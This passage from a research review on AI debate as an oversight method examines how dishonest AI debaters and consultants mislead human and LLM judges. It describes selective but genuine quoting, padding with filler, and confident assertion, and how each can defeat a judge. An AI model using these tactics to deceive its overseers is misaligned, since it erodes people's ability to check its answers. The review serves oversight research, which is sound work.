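| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 26% | 80% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 35% | 78% |

Human consultants quoted the most, and their judges were the least accurate. Each human debater quoted about 181 characters per round, less than half as much as a human consultant. GPT-4 consultants quoted much less new text than human consultants, but judges were at least as accurate with them. GPT-4 repeated quotes so often that counting every one would have overstated how much evidence it gave.

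Michael and colleagues also calculated how much judges learned per round, using log₂(p₁/p₀) divided by the number of rounds, where p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities the judge assigned to the correct answer at the beginning and at the end. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round in human debates and only 0.01 bits in human consultancies, even though consultants quoted more. The consultancy figure is so low partly because honest consultants moved judges toward the correct answer and dishonest ones moved them away from it, and the two effects nearly canceled out in the average.

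The lower accuracy in consultancies is probably due to the lack of an opponent rather than the number of quotes. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants quote more because judges have little reason to believe their claims, whereas a debater's claim gains some credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. Judges also asked consultants for more quotes. Participants advised each other to push consultants for lots of evidence, for example by requesting one long quote from the beginning of the story and another from the end. A large number of quotes can therefore reflect a judge's suspicion and reveal little about the expert's honesty.

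Khan and colleagues had copies of the same model debate each other on 400 questions and counted the quotes. Within each family of models, the more persuasive versions used more verified quotes. Weaker debaters were more likely to invent or repeat quotes, and stronger ones tended to quote long, verified passages. The number of quotes alone did not make a model persuasive, since the Claude models used the most but lost to GPT-4-Turbo, whose quotes were longer and rarely failed verification.

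The connection with skill was partly by design, because the model that critiqued some of the debaters' drafts was tasked with flagging repeated or unverified quotes and suggesting better ones.

In each of these debates, one copy of the model was honest and the other dishonest. The published averages combine the two, as do those of Michael and colleagues, so it is unknown for both experiments whether the number of quotes distinguishes honest debaters from dishonest ones.

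### How true quotes support a wrong answer

A dishonest debater in these experiments had plenty of passages to choose from. The stories averaged 27,700 characters in the study by Michael and colleagues, and a debater could quote less than 1% of that per turn. By the end, judges had seen 3.5% of the story in human debates and 5.8% in human consultancies. The debaters and consultants had chosen those passages, and the judges could not know what the rest of the story contained.

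The choice of questions also made selective quoting easier. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate experiments partly because its long stories allow debaters to quote strategically, and possibly deceptively. They used the most tempting wrong answer to each question because debaters can find many quotes that make it seem true. On other question sets, such as the exam questions in MMLU, the models often conceded because they couldn't make a persuasive case for a wrong answer. Quotes may be a better sign of honesty on questions where fewer quotes seem to support the wrong answer.

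The debate about the Russian spy Pashkov, from the study by Michael and colleagues, shows how a genuine quote can mislead. The wrong answer was that he sold arms to the Cubans so that they would cause trouble for the Americans. The dishonest debater opened with three quotes and the honest debater with two. In one of the three, Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." This genuine quote addresses his motive directly, but he is speaking to people he is about to frame. The honest debater later quoted the passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car. That quote helped persuade the judge, who noticed that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story. The interface made this easy to see because it listed all quotes in the order they appear in the text.

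Another judge considered the same question in a consultancy and got it wrong. The consultant defended the wrong answer and began with several accurate quotes, including one about two Cuban agents buying small arms. The quotes showed that the sale fit into a spy story but not why Pashkov made it, and there was no opponent to bring up the invoice.

A dishonest expert copies this cue by quoting selectively. In the consultancies that human judges got wrong, Khan and colleagues often found that the consultant had quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided those that refuted it, so judges often failed to draw out the key evidence even when they asked for it. Participants in the study by Michael and colleagues advised dishonest consultants in this situation to claim that the story contained no evidence for the other answer.

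A judge who receives no contrary evidence learns very little about whether the consultant is honest. Suppose that dishonest consultants hide such evidence 90% of the time (an invented figure) and that honest consultants have none to show. If both kinds are equally common, a consultant who shows no contrary evidence has a 53% chance of being honest (odds of 10 to 9). More quotes for the consultant's own answer would help the judge only if a dishonest consultant would have struggled to find them.

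An opponent can supply the missing passage only if they find it. Khan and colleagues report that in debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater often did not use a passage from the story that clearly proved the correct answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims. Honest debaters also repeated quotes from earlier rounds when they should have presented new ones.

In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text. A judge who expects the honest debater to have the better quotes will tend to get such questions wrong, however well the honest debater argues.

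### Few quotes as a sign of a dishonest AI

At their feedback meetings, participants in Michael and colleagues' study advised each other to watch for AI arguments with very few quotes, or with quotes unrelated to the rest of the argument. They took both as signs of dishonesty because the models were "bad at spin". When GPT-4 had to defend a wrong answer, it could not find passages that seemed to support that answer or explain convincingly why they did.

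The advice fits the results for GPT-4 consultants. Judges were right 87% of the time when the consultant was dishonest, but only 74% of the time when it was honest. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges could be confident of the answer once they caught the model in a clumsy lie, while an honest model could never fully remove their doubts. Suspicion of arguments with few quotes may have added to those doubts, since GPT-4 consultants as a group quoted less than half as much new text as human ones. If the honest ones also quoted little, the advice would have turned judges against some of them. But Michael and colleagues did not report separately how much honest and dishonest consultants quoted, and the advice came from discussion, not from a count.

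Like the other tips for judging GPT-4, this one could stop working once models became better at defending wrong answers. Michael and colleagues finished collecting data in August 2023, and by that winter the dishonest AI consultants in Khan and colleagues' study were quoting selectively enough to mislead human judges.

Another tip from the same meetings was to tell the AI that it would lose the judge's vote unless it replied only with quotes. This is a sensible way to get evidence from a model that avoids giving it, but if honest and dishonest models both comply, the judge can no longer use the number of quotes to tell them apart.

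Checking whether a quote is related to the claim is more useful than counting quotes, because the judge has to consider what the quote would prove. Relevance then becomes part of the content rather than a cue. This check is still not enough against a debater who chooses quotes well. The quote about a disturbance near the United States, for example, was relevant to Pashkov's motive. Participants also recommended asking for the text around a quote. This would expose the clipped sentence about Oren's payment, because the missing words come immediately before it, but not Pashkov, who plants the invoice much later in the story.

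## Length

A debater who writes more can include more quotations and arguments, so a longer response may be a better one. But some judges prefer longer responses even when the extra words add nothing, which researchers call *verbosity bias*. Researchers have found this bias in many LLM judges, though they disagree about how strong it still is. They have hardly tested for it in human debate judges.

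### A tournament between short and long arguments

Khan and colleagues had Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo write arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. These six debaters competed in a tournament on 291 questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Each pair debated every question twice, switching sides the second time. The debaters' Elo ratings, calculated from their win rates, rose notably with the length of their arguments.

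Every debater defended the correct answer as often as the incorrect one, so having the easier side does not explain why the longer arguments won. But they may have had better content. With 300 words, a debater can quote more of the story and answer more of the opponent's points, and a judge should give credit for that. Khan and colleagues interpret the result as a preference for long arguments over "shorter, more truthful responses", but the tournament ratings measure only how often a debater won. They show that a debater with more words has an advantage, but not how much of it comes from length alone.

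Even so, the advantage explains why Khan and colleagues could not tell whether revising a draft in response to criticism made it better or only longer. The critic was partly responsible for the extra length, because debaters given five suggestions tried to follow all of them and ignored the word limit. Khan and colleagues therefore restricted the critic to two suggestions and 150 words, and enforced a strict word limit on the arguments.

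Under these limits, debaters that revised their drafts were still more persuasive than those that did not, so length was probably not the only reason revision had worked. Revision was less effective than generating several drafts and picking the most persuasive. Revised arguments still tended to be longer than others, even within the limits, so length may explain part of the remaining improvement.

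### Human judges

Khan and colleagues also varied length for human judges in one of their preliminary experiments. Debaters wrote either 80 to 110 or 300 to 350 words per argument on 32 questions, and the judges gave 578 verdicts. In all the preliminary and final experiments with GPT-4 debaters, people were right in 86% to 92% of the debates they read without asking questions. If that range covers the short and long debates separately, accuracy differed between them by at most six percentage points.

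The six-point difference could easily be chance, so the experiment doesn't clearly show that length made people more or less accurate. If the verdicts were split evenly between short and long arguments and between debate and consultancy, each length had about 145 debate verdicts, and the margin of error for the difference would be about seven points (calculated here).

In the survey of 16 judges, nine (56%) said longer debate arguments were easier to judge, and six (38%) said length made no difference. Seven would have liked more than three rounds. The survey came before the experiment with short and long arguments, so the judges were comparing debates they remembered from before the researchers enforced word limits. Longer arguments may have been easier to judge because they explained more of a story the judge had never read. The survey did not test whether the judges who preferred longer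 arguments also did better with them.

The experiment does not show whether people favor the longer of two arguments, because both debaters in a debate had the same length limit. To find out, researchers would have to give the debaters different limits or add filler to one side's argument.

Older research on persuasion suggests that the effect of length depends on how carefully a person is thinking. Petty and Cacioppo (1984) found that a larger number of arguments persuades people who are not thinking hard. This seems to conflict with Chaiken's experiment, in which the less involved students went by the speaker's likability and ignored how many arguments he gave. But people who want a shortcut may use the most noticeable cue, which in Chaiken's experiment may have been likability, because the speaker was openly fond or contemptuous of students like them. Debate judges have more reason to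 think carefully than either group, so length may influence them less.

Length could also have distorted the comparison between debate and consultancy. Two debaters can write twice as much as one consultant, so judges might have done better in debates because they had more to read. In their next experiment, Khan and colleagues therefore gave consultants twice as many words as debaters, and judges were still more accurate in debates.

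### Adding filler to answers

Most recent measurements of verbosity bias in LLM judges come from ordinary question answering, where a judge compares two answers and neither side replies to the other. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang audited four sizes of Qwen3 and four releases of MiniMax as LLM judges. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer is better and the other is superficially appealing. To measure verbosity bias, they added a fixed piece of generic, harmless filler that makes an answer longer without improving it.

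The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, had a verbosity bias of 0.547, compared with about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Yang and colleagues do not give a formula for the score, so 0.13 does not necessarily mean that filler changed 13% of the verdicts. They conclude that stronger judges are less biased but still have some bias.

Qwen3-1.7B picked the better answer in only 46% of the LLMBar pairs, below the 50% expected from guessing. The largest Qwen3 model, with 32 billion parameters, reached 68%. A judge that can barely tell which answer is better has little to judge by except the surface features of the text. But the MiniMax models differ from the small Qwen3 model in more than ability, and Yang and colleagues describe the link between judge strength and lower bias as an association whose cause they have not established.

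Adding filler to an answer tests whether a judge rewards useless words, but a judge could also pass this test by ignoring length even when the longer answer is more complete. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested both possibilities. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long but with no new facts. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other was roughly its first 40%. Judges could also declare a tie.

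For the expanded answers, Soumik calculated

b = P(judge prefers the longer answer) − P(judge prefers the shorter answer)

Llama 3.3-70B tended to choose the longer answer, scoring 0.44 on a scale where a judge that always declared a tie would score 0 and one that always chose the longer answer would score 1. Without ties, that score would mean choosing the longer answer 72% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored almost as high, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer slightly more often, but with only 50 pairs, this could be due to chance.

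When the longer answer was more complete, each of the five judges chose it in 88% to 100% of the pairs. Llama and the Gemini models can therefore recognize missing content, yet they still reward filler. None of the methods Soumik tried for making the judges fairer, such as asking them to reason step by step, consistently reduced this bias in all five. The sample is small, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all the filler, so judges might react differently to filler that a debater would write.

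### Why another study found almost no bias

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a very different result with 21 LLM judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used existing pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a common test set for LLM judges, and calculated the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict. It was below 0.011 for every judge, including all five that Soumik used.

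| Judge | Preference for expanded answers (Soumik) | Correlation of length with verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 0.0035 |

The two columns use different scales, and they also rank the judges differently. Claude Sonnet 4 has the highest correlation of the five and is also the only judge with more than a negligible preference for shorter answers. MiniMax-M2.7 has a correlation of 0.0004, although the MiniMax judges were clearly sensitive to filler in the audit by Yang and colleagues.

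The difference probably comes from the answers. In MT-Bench, one answer may be longer because it is more thorough, repeats itself or goes off topic. A judge could reward length in some pairs and penalize it in others, with an average effect close to zero. Soumik and Yang and colleagues deliberately added useless words, so judges who preferred the longer answer were responding to length itself.

The correlations are also surprisingly low. Even a judge with no verbosity bias would tend to choose longer answers if they were often more complete, as Soumik's judges did when part of an answer was missing. A judge could therefore take length into account and still show a correlation near zero. The low correlations do suggest that length explained very few of the verdicts on these answers, under the one set of judging instructions that Norman and colleagues used.

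The filler tests matter more for debate, because a dishonest debater can add filler on purpose. Of the newest judges that Norman and colleagues studied, only MiniMax-M2.7 was also in one of these tests. It is still unknown how strongly the others, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, react to deliberate padding, and this can't be inferred from their low correlations.

### How little length says about honesty

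When both debaters have the same word limit, there is little reason to expect the honest one to write more. In the debates that Khan and colleagues used to measure accuracy, both debaters were copies of one model, with nearly identical prompts and the same 100-word target. The researchers did not publish separate word counts for honest and dishonest debaters, but the longer argument should be the honest one in close to 50% of such debates.

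Without a length limit, the honest debater might have more evidence to present and so write more, but the dishonest debater might need more words to explain evidence away. Either could also write more just to impress the judge. Padding is about the easiest form of mimicry, because a debater can repeat a point in different words without knowing anything about the story.

The harm depends on who uses it. Suppose that a judge would be right in 76% of debates without any padding, at odds of 76 to 24, and has a preference for padding as strong as Llama's in Soumik's test. With no ties, that preference corresponds to odds of 72 to 28, or about 2.6 to 1. If padding is independent of everything else in the debate, its odds can be multiplied or divided into the others (calculated here):

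| Who pads | How often the judge is right |
|---|---|
| Neither debater, or both equally | 76% |
| Honest debater only | 89% |
| Dishonest debater only | 55% |

If a randomly chosen debater padded in each debate, the judge would be right about 72% of the time, only four percentage points lower than without padding. If the dishonest debater always padded and the honest one never did, the judge would do little better than guessing. Average accuracy in ordinary debates may therefore not reveal a weakness that a dishonest debater could exploit. These numbers are only an illustration, because an opponent in a real debate could point out the padding.

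### What a word limit does

Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100-word arguments and rejected any with fewer than 70 words or more than 150. They generated three candidates for every argument they needed, so that enough would usually pass. When too few did, they shortened one that was too long and marked where they had cut it.

The limit still let arguments vary in length. An argument of 150 words is more than twice as long as one of 70, so a judge could still favor the longer side. GPT-4-Turbo usually stayed close to the target of 100 words, but the other models varied more. In a preliminary test, Claude 2.1 sometimes wrote 70 words more than the prompt asked for.

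Under a limit, padding also takes space away from evidence and replies. A debater with 150 words who uses 50 of them to repeat a point has only 100 left. This matters only when the debater has more to say than the limit allows. A dishonest debater who runs out of evidence after 80 words can pad the remaining 70 without leaving any out.

The minimum length can force an honest debater to pad. If a single line of the story settles the question, the debater may need only 30 words to quote it and explain why. Cutting an argument off at the maximum can remove its most important point, which may come at the end. When the cut fell inside a quotation, the software closed the quotation there and checked the remaining words against the story. Those words could match exactly even if the missing ones changed their meaning.

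The most serious problem arises when the correct answer takes longer to defend than the incorrect one. In the story about Oren, a dishonest debater can claim in a few words that the company bribed him. The honest debater has to explain what the money was for, when he received it and why he turned back later. In the original design by Irving and colleagues, short statements are enough because the debaters can narrow their dispute to one point that the judge can check. A length limit is harder on the honest debater if no single point settles the dispute and the judge has to combine many pieces of evidence.

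Human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment did not clearly benefit from longer arguments, so a limit of about 100 words may do little harm in debates about short stories. This may not be true of other debates. Khan and colleagues consider it an open question whether their method would work when debaters need much more evidence, such as in a scientific dispute that depends on many publications.

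In tests of up to six rounds, adding rounds to a debate did not make LLM judges more accurate. GPT-4-Turbo did about as well with more rounds, and GPT-3.5-Turbo became noticeably less accurate after the second. Extra rounds can let the opponent answer each part of a long argument, but they give both the honest and the dishonest debater more room to explain, and a weak judge has more text to keep track of.

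### Adjusting the score for length

Researchers can correct the results for length afterward instead of limiting what debaters write. Dubois and colleagues introduced such a correction in 2024, the length-controlled win rate, for comparing models by how often an LLM judge prefers their answers. A simplified version uses the same kind of equation as the citation study by Miroyan and colleagues. It adds γ · d to the difference in general strength between A and B, where d is how much longer A's argument is than B's and γ is how strongly length affects the verdict. Researchers estimate the strengths and γ from many verdicts, then set γ · d to zero and calculate how often A would win if length made no difference.

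In an invented example, A writes longer arguments than B and wins 60% of their debates, which corresponds to a total of 0.41 in the equation. If length accounts for 0.30 of that, most of A's apparent advantage came from writing more, and the remaining 0.11 gives A an adjusted win rate of 53%.

According to the literature review in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), this correction made win rates harder to manipulate with long answers. The resulting rankings also agreed better with those from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers from different models.

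But the equation does not separate the effect of an argument's length from the effect of what the extra words contain. The same review cites another analysis from 2024, which argued that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information. If that is also true in debates, the correction would penalize honest debaters for presenting more evidence. Researchers could avoid this by estimating γ from arguments lengthened only with filler, so that the correction would remove only the effect of useless words.

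To protect a judge, a correction also has to be applied to individual verdicts. Suppose a judge gives the longer debater a 55% chance of being right, and length again accounts for 0.30 in the equation. The correction lowers that chance to about 48%, so the other debater wins. This would be a mistake if the longer argument contained the passage that settled the question. A correction that improves rankings across hundreds of debates can still reverse a correct verdict in one of them.

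## Confidence

A debater's *expressed confidence* is how sure it sounds. It shows in phrases such as "beyond all question" or "it seems", and in how often the debater qualifies a claim. This differs from the judge's confidence, which is the probability the judge gives to each answer. Debaters can influence this probability in many ways, most of which involve evidence. Expressed confidence acts as a cue when it raises the judge's confidence in an answer without any change in the evidence.

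### When it makes sense to trust a confident speaker

Listening to confident people is often sensible. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, give the example of two friends choosing between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one, while Ben knows nothing about either. Ava will probably sound surer than Ben, and he does well to go along with her even if she never mentions her sister, because they both want a good meal together.

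Ben is following the *confidence heuristic*, which Thomas and McFadyen modeled mathematically in 1995. The model assumes that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find a claim more persuasive the more confidently someone states it. Thomas and McFadyen proved that under these assumptions, two people with the same interests but different information reliably reach the best joint decision.

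A simplified example shows why. Suppose that Ava's information points to the better restaurant 90% of the time and Ben's 60% of the time, that the two are independent, and that both friends report these numbers truthfully. Ava's odds of being right are 9 to 1 and Ben's are 3 to 2, so when they disagree, the odds are 6 to 1 that Ava is right. They choose the better restaurant 90% of the time if they always follow the more confident person, but only 75% of the time if they toss a coin whenever they disagree.

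Pulford and colleagues tested the model on pairs of students who earned money by agreeing on the right answer. In the first experiment, 56 students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a composite picture of the suspect that their partner could not see. One partner's composite closely resembled one of the photographs, and the other's resembled none of them. Students with the better composite tended to be more confident and to persuade their partners, as the model predicts. In a later experiment with geometric shapes, the effect was about as strong when the pairs exchanged text messages as when they talked face to face, so people can also detect confidence in writing.

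The most telling sign of confidence in these experiments was suggesting an answer first. Judges could not use this in Michael and colleagues' debates because both opening statements appeared at once.

### Why the model fails in a debate

The model does not apply to a used-car dealer who confidently promises that a car will last another five years. The dealer knows more about the car than the customer, but profits from the sale whether or not the promise is true. Similarly, an AI debater wins by being believed, and the experimenters choose which answer it defends, so it has a reason to sound sure even when its evidence is weak.

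How misleading this is depends on how often each side sounds certain. Let h be the probability that an honest debater sounds certain, and d the probability that a dishonest one does. If these are independent and only one debater in a debate sounds certain, the probability that this debater is the honest one is

v = h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + d(1 − h)]

The validity of confidence as a cue is the chance that, when only one debater sounds certain, that debater is the honest one. If honest debaters sound certain 80% of the time and dishonest debaters 40% of the time, independently of each other, the validity is 86%. It drops to 50% if dishonest debaters sound certain 80% of the time. If they sound certain 95% of the time, it drops to 17%, and the judge would do better to trust the debater who hedges.

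People change how confident they sound when it benefits them. Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013) had participants tell each other how confident they were about their IQ test scores before deciding whether to enter a contest for the higher score. Men overstated their confidence when they stood to gain by deterring the other player from entering. Both men and women understated it when they stood to gain by encouraging the other player to enter.

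*Confidence signalling aids deception in strategic interactions* (Pulford, Mangiarulo and Colman, 2025) gave 55 pairs of students a reason to deceive each other. Each pair judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target, and only one partner had useful evidence. If both wrote down the right answer, each earned 30 points, but a student who was right alone earned 60 and left the partner with 10 or nothing. Students with good evidence wrote the right answer 97% of the time, but the last answer they said aloud was right only 91% of the time. Those who deceived their partners did so mainly by holding back the right answer at the start.

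Students spoke first in 76% of the trials in which they had good evidence and only 24% of those in which they did not. Confidence remained informative because informed students usually chose not to cheat. There is little reason to expect the same restraint from a model trained to win debates.

### Overconfident advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers. Each adviser estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One was reasonably well *calibrated*, which means that about 70% of the stocks given a 70% chance of rising did rise. The other was overconfident and gave more extreme estimates. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

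An early account of the research, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), reports that the advisers evaluated 24 stocks and were right about equally many of them, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident one. Price and Stone also found that an adviser's confidence affected how many correct predictions students thought the adviser had made.

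Relying on an overconfident adviser can be worse than having no adviser. Suppose an adviser is right 70% of the time but claims to be 95% sure. Under the scoring rule used by Michael and colleagues, a judge who adopted the 95% figure would average −1.35 points. A judge who gave the adviser's answer 70% would average −0.88, and one who ignored the adviser and stayed at 50% would score −1. These scores are this report's own calculations and exclude the penalty for extra rounds. The judges at 95% and 70% would pick the same winners, so a count of correct verdicts would not reveal the harm.

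Jurors also pay attention to confidence. In *Factoring the Role of Eyewitness Evidence in the Courtroom*, 1,684 people representative of the US population watched mock trial videos that varied in seven ways. The witness's confidence mattered most to them, especially the confidence shown in the courtroom, regardless of how confident the witness had reportedly been at the police lineup. Across the research as a whole, the effect of confidence appears modest, according to the review *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*.

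Confidence can make a lie more believable. Tetterton and Warren (2005), in *Using Witness Confidence Can Impair the Ability to Detect Deception*, showed students videos of four witnesses, two confident and two hesitant. One witness in each pair lied, so confidence did not indicate who was lying. The students rated the confident witnesses as more truthful and did no better than chance at detecting the lies. Very few said they had relied on confidence, even among those told to use it. With only four witnesses, however, something else about the two confident ones may have made them more believable.

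### What happens when an error comes to light

Confidence can also backfire. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) found that an error damages a witness's credibility more when the witness was confident about it.

In the first of two experiments described in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007), 48 students read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a theft on campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half of the versions turned out to be wrong by an hour and a half about when the thief had left. Students found the confident witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. They were as likely to reach a guilty verdict when an uncertain witness had made the error as when a confident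 witness had made none.

The second experiment was more like a debate, because 103 participants compared two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. At first, the participants found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, the participants found the uncertain witness more credible. The error had nothing to do with the accident, but it showed that the confident witness could be sure and wrong.

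MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found in further experiments with opposing witnesses that people ultimately believed the witness whose confidence had matched their accuracy. Comparing confidence with accuracy takes effort, however. In an experiment in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, two witnesses were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when right. Adults later trusted the second witness, but adults under cognitive load trusted the one who was always confident, as did five- and six-year-old children. A judge who has to keep track of two debaters and a story they have never read may also find it hard to remember how confident each debater was about each claim.

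The adviser and witness experiments seem to conflict, since students preferred overconfident advisers but distrusted overconfident witnesses. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, suspected that errors had been easier to notice in the witness experiments. They tested this by having 377 people estimate strangers' weights from photographs. Participants could revise their estimates after hearing from a fictional adviser. Confident advisers claimed to be about 95% sure and hesitant ones about 30%. Half of the advisers in each group were always right and half were always wrong.

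Participants either learned after each photograph how accurate the adviser had been, never learned it, or could pay one ticket for a prize lottery to find out. Sah and colleagues measured persuasiveness as

|final estimate − first estimate| / |adviser's estimate − first estimate|

A participant who first guessed 160 pounds, heard 190 from the adviser and settled on 178 would have a score of 0.6.

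| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |

Without feedback, confident advisers were much more persuasive than hesitant ones, whether they were right or wrong. With free feedback, the remaining difference could be due to chance. Participants rated confident advisers who were always wrong as the least credible, but these advisers influenced their estimates about as much as hesitant advisers who were always wrong.

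When feedback cost a ticket, 53% of participants with a hesitant adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Confident speakers may therefore be more persuasive partly because people are less likely to check what they say.

### What an opponent adds

A judge in a consultancy is like a participant without feedback, because no one points out the consultant's errors. In a debate, the opponent does this. If the dishonest debater insists that Oren never received wages, the honest debater can quote the agent counting out Oren's "flying pay". The judge then has a reason to doubt the dishonest debater's other confident claims.

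However, the participants in these experiments learned about errors from the experimenters, whom they had no reason to doubt. A debate judge learns about an error from an opponent who also wants to win and may be making a false accusation. A verified quote can settle some of these disputes, but not a disagreement about a character's motives that the story never states. A dishonest debater can therefore sound certain at little risk by saving its strongest language for claims that no single passage contradicts.

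The opponent also needs time to respond. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges lost points for extra rounds, much as participants in Sah and colleagues' study gave up a lottery ticket to get feedback. If a confident opening makes judges less willing to give up points for another round, the debate may end before the opponent can expose an error.

Overconfidence can hurt an honest debater too. If the debater claims to be certain about every detail and gets one wrong, the opponent can easily use the mistake to undermine the rest of the argument. Admitting a weak point may limit this damage, but judges also treat concessions as a cue.

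### Language models expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten language models. After each of its speeches, a model privately estimated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates should average 50%. They averaged 72.9% after the opening speech and 83.3% after the last one. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final estimates were 75% or more.

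When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate of their own chance of winning rose from 64.1% to 75.2%, so differences in skill do not explain their overconfidence. When Prasad and Nguyen told them that their chance was exactly 50%, the average still rose from 50.0% to 57.1%. Having the easier side of a question does not explain the overconfidence either, because it should lower the opponent's starting estimate below 50%. The timing of the estimates may have contributed, since each model had seen its own latest speech but not its opponent's, although a well-calibrated estimate would have allowed for a good speech from the opponent too.

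Human debaters are also overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average. The students' estimates varied far more than the models' did, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points compared with about 8. A judge learns little from a debater's confidence in a particular debate if that debater is nearly always confident.

The judges did not see these private estimates during the debates, and a model could doubt its chances while sounding certain, so the estimates don't measure how confident a debater seemed to the judge. A debater that expected to fool the judge could also truthfully report a high chance of winning while defending a wrong answer. Even so, the estimates suggest that asking debaters to state their odds would help a judge little, because both would often give high numbers. When copies of a model debated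 and could see each other's estimates, the average estimate still rose from 63.5% to 74.2%.

One change to the prompt that helped was requiring the models to consider why their opponent might win as well as why they might. Their average confidence then rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. These models all date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may be better calibrated.

### A forceful falsehood against a plain truth

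In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested whether LLM judges fall for a confident false answer. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally. Another argued forcefully and emotionally for a false answer, and its prompt forbade any sign of doubt. A third copy read both arguments, with no rebuttals, and chose between them.

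In one example, the question is which old Spanish football club with a white and black kit has a name beginning with "Real". The correct answer is Real Union, but the persuasive model's answer is "the legendary club, Real Madrid!!"

Agarwal and Khanna measured how often the judge chose the false answer, and also how confident it was when it did. For the second purpose they proposed the *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate*:

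CW-POR = (sum of cᵢ over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of cᵢ over all verdicts)

Here cᵢ is the judge's confidence in verdict i. It multiplies the judge's own rating, as a fraction of 5, by the probability the model assigned to its choice. A rating of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose a judge is wrong in three of ten debates, with a confidence of 0.9 each time, and right in the other seven, with a confidence of 0.6. The ordinary error rate is 30%, but the confidence-weighted rate is 2.7/6.9, or 39%, because the judge was more confident when it was wrong.

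The five judges, open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the false answer with high confidence. Most made confident errors least often when answers were limited to 90 to 120 words. But the experiment cannot show how much the debater's expressed confidence contributed to these errors. The persuasive answers were emotional as well as confident, and a judge that already treated a misconception as true might have chosen it even if the debater had presented it calmly. Comparing a forceful and a neutral version of the same false answer would have separated these explanations.

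The judges also didn't see either side reply to the other, so the results apply more to LLM judges who see two isolated answers than to judges of a full debate.

### Is the more confident debater usually the honest one?

Neither of these experiments with language models measured the validity of expressed confidence. Prasad and Nguyen's policy questions had no known right answer, and their LLM judges sometimes disagreed about who had won. Agarwal and Khanna always assigned the forceful style to the false answer, so the style's validity was 0% by design.

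In debates with a known right answer, the validity of confidence as a cue could easily be close to 50%. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the same model argued both sides as persuasively as it could, so both debaters had the same reason to sound sure. This is an inference from the design, not a measurement. Validity could be higher with a weaker debater that hedges when it can't find good evidence for a wrong answer.

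Research on eyewitnesses shows that confidence can become a less reliable cue to accuracy even when nobody is trying to deceive. Under what researchers call "pristine" conditions, a witness's confidence in identifying a suspect is a fairly good guide to accuracy. But Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how a hesitant witness becomes more confident after a police officer tells them they made the right choice. By the trial, the jury may see an honest witness who is very sure but mistaken.

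Rewriting arguments to sound more or less certain could show how much judges rely on confidence, but comparing only two levels might miss part of the effect. In *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also appear more expert by varying their confidence between predictions, even if this made them less confident on average. A dishonest debater could exploit this by hedging on minor points and sounding certain about the one that decides the debate.

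## Specific detail

A specific claim gives details such as names, amounts, times or the order of events. Without them, a debater can sound certain while committing to very little. For example, "Oren was beyond all question compromised" is forceful but leaves out who compromised him, how and when. Details count as content when they bear on the answer, and as a cue when they only make the debater seem well informed.

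### Three claims about Oren

Adding detail to a claim can only make it less likely to be true. "The company bribed Oren in the depot bar" is false if the company didn't bribe Oren, and also if it bribed him somewhere else. Each detail gives the opponent, who has read the story, another chance to find a contradiction. An honest debater can take details from the story, while a dishonest one who invents them risks being refuted. So in principle, judges have reason to trust precise claims more than vague ones.

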